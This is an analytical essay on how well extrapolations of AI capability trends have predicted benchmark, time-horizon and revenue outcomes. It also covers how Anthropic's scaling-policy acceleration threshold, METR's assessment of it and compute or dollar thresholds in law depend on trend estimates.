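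None of these intervals allows for another break. The series had one break in six half-years. If the chance of another were one in six each half-year, the chance of at least one would be 31% by June 2027 and 67% by June 2029. One event is a very poor basis for estimating this rate, but the formula sets the rate to zero, which is harder to defend. If the average step doubled immediately, the index would reach 189 in June 2027, just above the three-step interval, and if progress stopped, it would stay at 162.5, just below the interval.

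## How published extrapolations have turned out

Forecast intervals that leave out future breaks should miss the outcome too often. Checking this requires forecasts published before the outcome was known, with a clear number and date. Few such forecasts exist for AI, and most cover only 2025 and 2026.

### Three benchmarks, a year ahead

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) made one of the most explicit sets of forecasts, predicting how well AI agents (language models that can run commands and work through many steps) would do on three benchmarks at the start of 2026. The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs to fix), Cybench (problems from cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research problems, on which a human expert scores 1).

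They first compared six methods by rolling-origin evaluation on 38 older models and six other benchmarks, adding the models in four groups by release date. Two methods used an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from the release date or training compute. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert it to a score. The measure was either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on other benchmarks.

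These are the typical errors on frontier models, in percentage points:

| Measure of ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for the real forecasts because companies had stopped publishing training compute and few frontier models had enough benchmark results for PC-1. Some test windows were only two months long, so the 9.5-point error was weak evidence of how accurate a forecast eleven months ahead would be.

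They made two versions of the forecast because results depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one. The forecasts for simple agents were 54% on SWE-Bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, but these can't be scored because nobody appears to have run that simple agent on the models of late 2025. The forecasts for the best agents can be scored because Epoch AI collected the top results at the end of 2025 to grade a separate survey. For RE-Bench they made only one forecast, based on results that METR had obtained without much tuning.

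| Benchmark | Best score when 2025 began | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | | 40% | 40.7% |

The statistical forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench error is about 24% of the fitted S-curve's range, which ran from 0 to 1.67. On a common scale, the three errors have a typical size of 17 points, nearly twice the error in the backtest. Some of the RE-Bench miss comes from comparing a forecast for lightly tuned agents with the best reported score, which covers only five of the seven tasks.

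Most of the models used in the fit predate reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this could make their forecasts too low, and it probably did on two of the three benchmarks. This is the problem described in the previous section, where a break falls near the end of the data and the fitted slope comes mainly from before the break.

The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was instead too high, perhaps because of the assumed ceiling. The S-curve allowed scores up to 100%, but in Epoch AI's own runs only 87% of the problems had ever been solved by any model, so a forecast of 87% required one model to solve about as many problems as all of them together. Assuming that the best score would stay at 71.7% would have missed by 9 points, not much worse than the forecast, whereas the same assumption would have missed by 47 points on Cybench.

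Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that agents would score 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that score by the end of 2025, a year early but inside the interval. However, the interval was almost eight years wide, so the outcome was likely to fall inside it, and most of that width came after the predicted date. They forecast a score of 90% on SWE-Bench Verified for March 2026, with an interval starting in October 2025. The score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which is compatible with that forecast.

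### The same questions put to people

The AI Digest ran the survey in the table, asking 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was closer to the actual result than the statistical forecast on RE-Bench, and slightly further off on the other two.

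Survey participants could react to news that would be just one more data point in a fitted curve. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Participants apparently overreacted a little, but the later forecasts were still much closer.

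Forecasters did worse where they had less data. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains part of the error, but many participants also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

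Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Answering 50% to every question would have given a slightly lower average squared error (0.250 against 0.258). These questions had no series to extrapolate, and participants doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

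Participants could add 80% intervals, and about a third did. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, with an average of 81%. For revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark average is close to the intended 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because the 149 intervals for RE-Bench, for example, were all checked against the same outcome and so amount to one test.

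### The seven-month doubling time

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted from a doubling time of about seven months that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. It added that growth might have sped up in 2024. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. Extending both rates from that point gives the following, where the four-month column stands for the faster growth that METR thought possible:

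| Model | Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 6.0 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3.5 hours | 10 hours | At least 16 hours |

The seven-month trend's forecasts were too low every time, by a growing factor. METR changed its task suite between the second and third rows, which explains some, but not most, of the later gap. Opus 4.6's interval starts at 5.3 hours, twice the seven-month forecast, and includes the four-month forecast. The faster rate forecast better even though it was based on only a few models and the long-run trend on six years of data, as should happen after a real change in slope.

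The five-year prediction is still unresolved. A horizon that starts at 50 minutes would reach one working month (167 hours) in August 2029 at the slower rate and in September 2027 at the faster one.

Later forecasters knew about the speed-up, but their forecasts still seem to have been too low. In January, Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, gave a median forecast of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15. METR's measurement for Mythos Preview passed her 20th percentile in May. She had already replaced that forecast in March, when she wrote that she expected more than 100 hours.

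The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what 80% horizon the best model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. In May the record was 3.1 hours. Reaching the forecast required a 10% increase, which takes two weeks if horizons double every four months and four weeks if they double every seven. The median forecast could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

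It may never be possible to score either forecast precisely, because Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours, and METR's November update uses different tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which also checks an earlier trend against later models, follows METR's rule for fitting and leaves out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where readings are unreliable. That is reasonable for estimating a slope, but a check on old forecasts would lose the models most likely to show that the forecasts were too low.

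### AI 2027, behind and then ahead

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author, in April 2025. It is the best-known forecast that progress would run well ahead of past trends. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research and improves itself faster and faster.

By August 2025, benchmark scores were behind the scenario's schedule. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the end of that month, while the best score so far was about 75%. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. The accelerating line on the scenario's chart also reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

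In self-assessments of the scenario, actual progress was first estimated at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The 80% horizon gives a similar result. The scenario's line reached 4 hours at nine months after publication, while METR's record was only 3 hours 6 minutes after thirteen months, so progress on this measure was at most about two-thirds of the predicted pace.

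A constant pace of 75% would move events from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo said in November 2026 that it seemed the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". The AI Futures Project had just shortened its timelines in response to METR's study of Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which covers that update, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

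Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold speed-up at Anthropic was several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Whether the scenario looks too slow or too fast depends on the measure, because benchmark levels had been running behind it while the estimated speed of research was ahead. The research-speed comparison is much less certain, since METR's interval for the speed-up runs from roughly 1.3x to 3x, and a value near the lower end could easily put actual progress behind the scenario. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration, which would be a different cause from the feedback loop that drives the scenario.

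Outcomes have fallen on both sides of AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling, and said this might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. The best model's horizon was 2.3 hours. Mowshowitz reports that for 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15x to 1.3x, which is below METR's central estimate. Only the 2026 forecast counts as an ordinary miss, because the 8-hour figure described a fast case rather than his median.

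### Horizons on real research tasks

All of these comparisons use benchmarks or company indexes. In November 2026, Naam argued that both the benchmark horizons and the forecasts built on them badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google had published about agents helping their researchers, he put the horizon at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI (after allowing for ambiguous or impossible assignments) and 9 minutes for Google.

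Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times longer, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times longer. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either kind of forecast implied.

METR's tasks measure something different. The human times in its suite are for a skilled programmer new to the problem, and Naam notes that METR thought an expert already working in the area might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, which is seven or eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's tasks also have clear, automatically checked answers, and METR found that success drops substantially when people judge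 the whole result instead.

Other tests on real work support Naam's claim about the level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

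The claim about growth is weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which is enough to fit METR's curve roughly, taking the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
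| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles every five months, only slightly slower than METR's benchmark trend, but the 80% horizon takes about nineteen months to double. An analyst could therefore conclude from the same data that progress is nearly as fast as the benchmark trend or far slower, depending on the success rate they pick. Naam picked 80%, though his data cover a shorter period. The implied 80% figures are also uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to. The difference could still be real, since agents may be getting better at long tasks while continuing to fail on many short ones, for reasons such as missing context. OpenAI's success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that serves models to users.

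Todd notes that AI models did worse on the messier of METR's original tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messy and less messy ones. If that holds for real work, messiness delays a given level of ability by a fixed time but doesn't change the growth rate. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, so applying this finding to real work is also an extrapolation.

Naam's argument doesn't change the scores of most forecasts in this section. Pimpale and colleagues, Cotra, the survey's participants and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were all predicting benchmark results. METR's seven-month trend was too slow for METR's own tasks, whether or not those tasks resemble a job. The argument does apply to METR's prediction about month-long tasks, which was conditional on its results carrying over to real software work. It matters most for AI 2027, whose story depends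 on AI doing real research. AI 2027 uses METR's definition of task length and acknowledges that real work might be quite different.

### How much so few outcomes can show

Forecasts that extended an existing trend in capability were mostly too low. The exceptions were the SWE-Bench Verified forecasts, which were too high, and the survey's median on FrontierMath, which was almost exact. Forecasts that assumed a dramatic acceleration in 2025 were too high. These results suggest that progress did speed up, but by less than the boldest forecasters expected at first.

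Several forecasts came out too low, but their errors are related, so they are not separate evidence of a general bias. METR's 2025 trend, Cotra's median and the expert panel's median all concern the same series, and one burst of progress made all three look low. The statistical forecasts and the survey erred in the same direction on all three benchmarks they shared. By the measure of independent series that Baumgärtner and Farmer used for solar costs, five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as only 1.4 independent forecasts. The probability that unbiased forecasts would all be too low by chance is about 3% for five independent forecasts, but nearer to 40% for 1.4.

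Interval widths are even harder to judge. Averaged over the survey's seven numerical questions, 77% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the target. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for seven independent quantities, but the intervals are so narrow that each has only a 60% chance of containing the outcome. The forecaster would still have a 42% chance of missing at most two of the seven, which would look acceptable for 80% intervals.

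## Trend estimates in safety decisions

Companies and governments also use trend estimates to decide when safety rules apply, so an error can change what someone is required to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for how fast those models are improving. The estimate of that rate comes from a short series with a recent break, and whoever calculates it has to choose the date of the break.

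### Two years of progress in one

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the two conditions in the July 2026 version of the policy. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the faster pace must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

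The choice of baseline can determine whether a rate of progress meets the first condition. Suppose a company's models improved by 12 index points in one year and 18 in the next, and now improve by 30 a year. The current rate is twice the average of the earlier two but only 1.7 times the faster one, so it would fail. By contrast, the words "or expect" make the standard easier to meet, because a company can expect two years of progress in one year without waiting until the year is over to observe it.

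Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Both safeguards take time to build. Greenblatt criticised an earlier version of the policy for not requiring stronger security until AI had sped up research roughly fivefold, and warned that measurements might lag well behind the real speed-up.

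### A slope ratio of 1.86 or 4.28

Anthropic measures its pace with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic splits the series at one of its models, estimates the slope on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic published the result for two possible breaks, which Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports:

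| Break at | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model changes the ratio from slightly below the threshold to more than twice the threshold. The slopes before the break are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the slope after it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only 61 days apart, so one extra index point adds six points a year to the slope, or about 0.4 to the ratio. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, the slope would have been a third lower and the ratio about 2.9.

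The two ratios would also lead to very different forecasts. Forecasting AI Futures converts them into time-horizon doubling times of about 1.6 and 0.7 months. In half a year, the horizon would grow about 13-fold at the slower rate and 380-fold at the faster one. The post presents such growth as a hypothetical and describes Mythos Preview as a probable outlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a trend line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the error range, while Mythos Preview was well above it, at 5.8 points.

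Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview, and the calculation uses only record-setting models. The ratio is therefore slow to reflect a return to the earlier trend. The eight-model line rises by 13.6 points a year, so it would take about five months to reach Mythos Preview's score. If Anthropic's progress had returned immediately to that line, no new model would have entered the series until September, and the ratio would not have changed.

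The old slope was also less certain than it appears in the table, since this line was flatter than either of the two slopes before the break. Dividing 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 gives a ratio of 2.1, which is above the threshold.

In April, the cause of the speed-up mattered more than its size. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that the gains came from human research. A change in slope caused by human research doesn't meet the policy's second condition, however steep it is.

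### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR (2026) had already found Anthropic's evidence on automated research weak in its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report. The report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It thought the report's staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

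In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic again judged its models to be below the threshold. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety documentation published with the model) gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x, as Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked through Anthropic's internal data. They also interviewed about fifteen key employees.

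METR's assessment, published on 5 November, estimated a slope ratio of 1.9 since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its newest data points were three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists as Models 2, 3 and 4. These models strengthened the case for acceleration, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace.

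With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, an acceleration is very likely, but it may not have reached 2x. Treating the confidence interval as a probability distribution, which is not strictly correct, gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. Their range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for errors that can't be detected from a fitted line, such as an index that measures the wrong tasks.

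The 1.9x figure is also an average over a year, so the current ratio would be higher if the pace has been rising. For example, a straight line would still give 1.9 if the pace rose steadily from the old rate in October 2025 to 2.8 times that rate in October 2026. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. But the ratio could be below 1.9 under the policy, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, while METR's is a fitted average, which can't be higher. Outsiders can't correct for either effect without the scores that Anthropic has not published.

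METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It estimates that AI accounts for around 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

### From productive researchers to faster progress

One way to check the attribution to AI is to estimate how much faster AI makes individual researchers and calculate the expected effect on overall progress. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a similar poll of 130 people in the spring. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company proportionally.

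Even if the 12x is exactly right, the calculation needs two further assumptions. Researchers discover better algorithms, but they need computing power to test their ideas. Progress in AI models also comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. A simple version is

pace of algorithmic progress = uplift^a

overall pace = 1 + s × (pace of algorithmic progress − 1)

Uplift is how many times faster researchers work, a is how much their labour matters relative to experiments, and s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. In Cotra's example, labour and experiments are equally important, so a is 0.5. If s is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, a 12x uplift makes algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.5 times as fast.

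Anthropic has made a much less optimistic assumption. In April it estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the 4x its staff had reported. In this formula, that implies an *a* of about 0.27, so a 12x uplift would speed up overall progress by only 1.6x. The same poll result could therefore put Anthropic well above or well below the threshold, depending on *a*, which is hard to measure.

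Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. She estimates, very roughly, that doubling progress today would take about a tenfold uplift. That agrees well with the polls, but the match is limited evidence because both numbers are rough.

Kwa (2026) estimates productivity from code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If that code is as useful per line as the earlier code, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. His lower bound also wouldn't establish much about the threshold, because a twofold uplift gives an overall pace of only about 1.25x even with *a* = 0.5.

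### Anthropic's response

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose how much the redactions affected its conclusions. The redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than it should for a question this important.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risk METR is worried about. His concern is reasonable for the methods, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the size of an effect, such as how much more a model now learns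 from the same amount of computation. However, METR notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing something sensitive.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's pace and its position relative to its policy. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and the public evidence.

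In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. If METR is right, Anthropic recognised the change at least three months late, despite having all the internal data.

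### Late reasoning training, or a jump at Mythos

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that the writer began that year and still uses, offers a simpler explanation for the break. The industry's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible in the public ECI without any unreleased models. Each company therefore had one doubling, at different dates. If large-scale reasoning training caused OpenAI's, perhaps the same technique reached Anthropic a year later.

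If reasoning training can double the pace without help from AI, the faster rate would become the policy's new baseline, because it also dates from before AI contributed much. The ratio would then drop from about 2 to about 1.

According to Rodriguez's summary, METR responds to such explanations by saying that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That answer is not very strong on the public evidence, because OpenAI's faster pace has lasted since 2024 and began when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. A better objection is that Anthropic already had reasoning models in early 2025, well before the break in its trend. But nostalgebraist's argument is about the scale of the training, and a company can introduce a technique long before it spends heavily on it.

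OpenAI's recent pace is a partial test, since its researchers also use AI agents. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's best score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or 16.5 points a year. This is close to the 14 to 15.5 points a year that Epoch estimates for the whole frontier since 2024. The pace did not double a second time at OpenAI over those months, which slightly favours nostalgebraist's reading. The table doesn't show what happened later in 2026, when METR thinks AI's contribution grew.

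dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller change of slope. Mythos is a larger model family than Opus, which could explain a one-off gain. METR argues against a jump alone, and dprkay accepts this. With both a jump and a new slope, though, the data fit quite well and the ratio falls to 1.63. If the new slope starts ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it, the ratio is 1.69.

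| Models and assumptions | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Up to Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Up to Mythos Preview, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| With them, as METR reports | 1.9 |
| With them, jump at Mythos and new slope | 1.63 |
| With them, jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Every estimate except the one in the second row is between 1.6 and 1.9. A speed-up therefore appears whichever break date is used and with or without the newest models, but none of these estimates reaches 2. Leaving out the Mythos models altogether has the opposite effect, because the recent Opus models improve by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. If both trends continued for long, the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up by learning from Mythos.

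METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so if a larger training run caused the jump, Anthropic must have trained the later Opus models with less compute than the trend implied. dprkay also lists hiring as an alternative cause. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

More AECI scores would distinguish some of these interpretations, but slowly. A slope ratio of 1.63 means about 25 points a year and 1.9 means about 29, a difference of about one point a quarter. If models scatter around the trend as much as they do on Epoch's index, an analyst would need about six quarterly scores to distinguish the two slopes.

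Other data could do it much sooner. Reasoning training happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A break in how fast pretraining improves, after adjusting for compute, would therefore count strongly against nostalgebraist's explanation, and a break only in the later stage would support it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, on thezvi, that OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has fallen over time, and has proposed it as a measure of pace. METR had comparable data from Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the details. It would also help to know how much compute went into reasoning training for each Claude model. If that compute jumped in late 2025, nostalgebraist would probably be right about how the acceleration started, though AI could still explain why it continued.

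### Thresholds in compute and dollars

Laws mostly use quantities that a developer can count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Since a company plans its training runs, it can tell whether a run will pass the threshold without fitting a trend or choosing a break date.

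Lawmakers need a forecast because they set a compute threshold years before most of the models it will cover are trained. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated in 2025, with 90% confidence, that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They estimated that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in an American export rule that the government has since withdrawn. For a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

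A rough calculation shows how the growth rate enters. Suppose 15 new models appear each year for every factor of ten in compute below the frontier, and the largest run of 2025 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These are the new models above each threshold from 2025 to 2028:

| Growth in the largest run | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 145 | 85 |
| 4.5x a year | 161 | 101 |
| 6x a year | 172 | 112 |

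Doubling the growth rate adds about a fifth to the count at the lower threshold and a third at the higher one. The assumed number of models matters more, since doubling it doubles every entry. The moving threshold's forecast is stable because it covers 15 models a year at any growth rate. Its disadvantage is that the same model, with the same dangerous abilities, could be covered one year but not the next.

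A different problem with dollar thresholds is that they depend on how cost is defined. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill valued the computation at cloud prices, which roughly double the estimated cost, so whether it covered a model near $100 million could depend on that definition. Epoch's estimates for owned chips put only one of the 59 models in its table, Grok 4, above $100 million.

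An outsider could rarely tell whether a model was above or below such a cost threshold. With an error range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, a model that appears to have cost $100 million could have cost between $30 million and $400 million. The developer would know from its bills, but a regulator would have to trust the developer's figures or audit them.

Combining the two tests also makes their effect change over time. Suppose 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million in 2024 and a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computation each year. By 2028, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model just above the compute threshold would cost $35 million. The bill would have exempted that model, although it used as much computation as a covered model from 2024. The exemption makes sense if the dollar test is meant to protect small developers from regulation, but it is a flaw if the test is meant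 to identify dangerous models, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when computation gets cheaper.

New York's legislature included a similar $100 million test when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Amendments in 2026 removed that test but kept a threshold of 10^26 operations. Like California's later law, SB 53, the final law applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies already calculate their revenue, so nobody has to estimate what each training run cost.

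### When to start preparing

Safeguards against theft and for internal monitoring can take a year or more to build, so the useful question for a developer is when to begin. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in T months at the old pace, progress is now r times as fast, and preparation takes L months. The latest safe start is

T/r − L

months from now. With twelve months of preparation, that gives:

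| Current pace | Capability two years away at the old pace | Capability three years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | Start in 12 months | Start in 24 months |
| 1.3x | Start in 6 months | Start in 16 months |
| 1.9x | Start within 3 weeks | Start in 7 months |
| 2x | Start now | Start in 6 months |
| 3x | 4 months too late | Start now |

If the pace doubles, the margin in the first column falls to zero. Across METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, the result goes from half a year of slack to a start that is already four months late. T is also uncertain, and an error of a few months in T matters as much as most of the disagreement about r. The calculation assumes the pace stays at its new level. If it keeps rising, as Cotra fears, every date in the table will be earlier.

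How cautious to be depends on the cost of each kind of error. If every month of being late costs k times as much as every month of being early, the cheapest plan accepts a chance of 1/(k + 1) of being late. Applied to METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a capability three years away at the old pace, that gives:

| A late month costs | Plan for a pace of | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| The same as an early month | 1.9x | 7 months from now |
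| 4 times as much | 2.2x | 4 months from now |
| 9 times as much | 2.4x | 3 months from now |
| 39 times as much | 2.8x | 1 month from now |

Acting on the upper end of a 95% interval therefore amounts to treating being a month late as about 39 times as bad as being a month early. This is defensible for security against theft, because nobody can take back a stolen model. A developer that strengthens its security too soon spends money early and inconveniences its researchers, but these harms are limited, and it still has the stronger security.

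This approach relies on the upper end of the estimate, which is its least stable part. In April, someone planning for the higher of Anthropic's two ratios would have prepared for a 4.28x speedup, at which a capability three years away would arrive in eight and a half months. Seven months later, the central estimate was 1.9x. An interval that includes every possible break date, model family and cause could justify almost any degree of urgency, most often just after one unusually good model.

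The main argument for waiting is the risk of a false alarm. A trend break found after a surprising score tends to look larger than it is, and simple break detection raises many false alarms. If a company repeatedly declares emergencies that don't happen, its staff will take the next one less seriously. After Mythos, Todd suggested watching indicators such as Anthropic's revenue growth for another three to six months, and the evidence became much clearer over that time.

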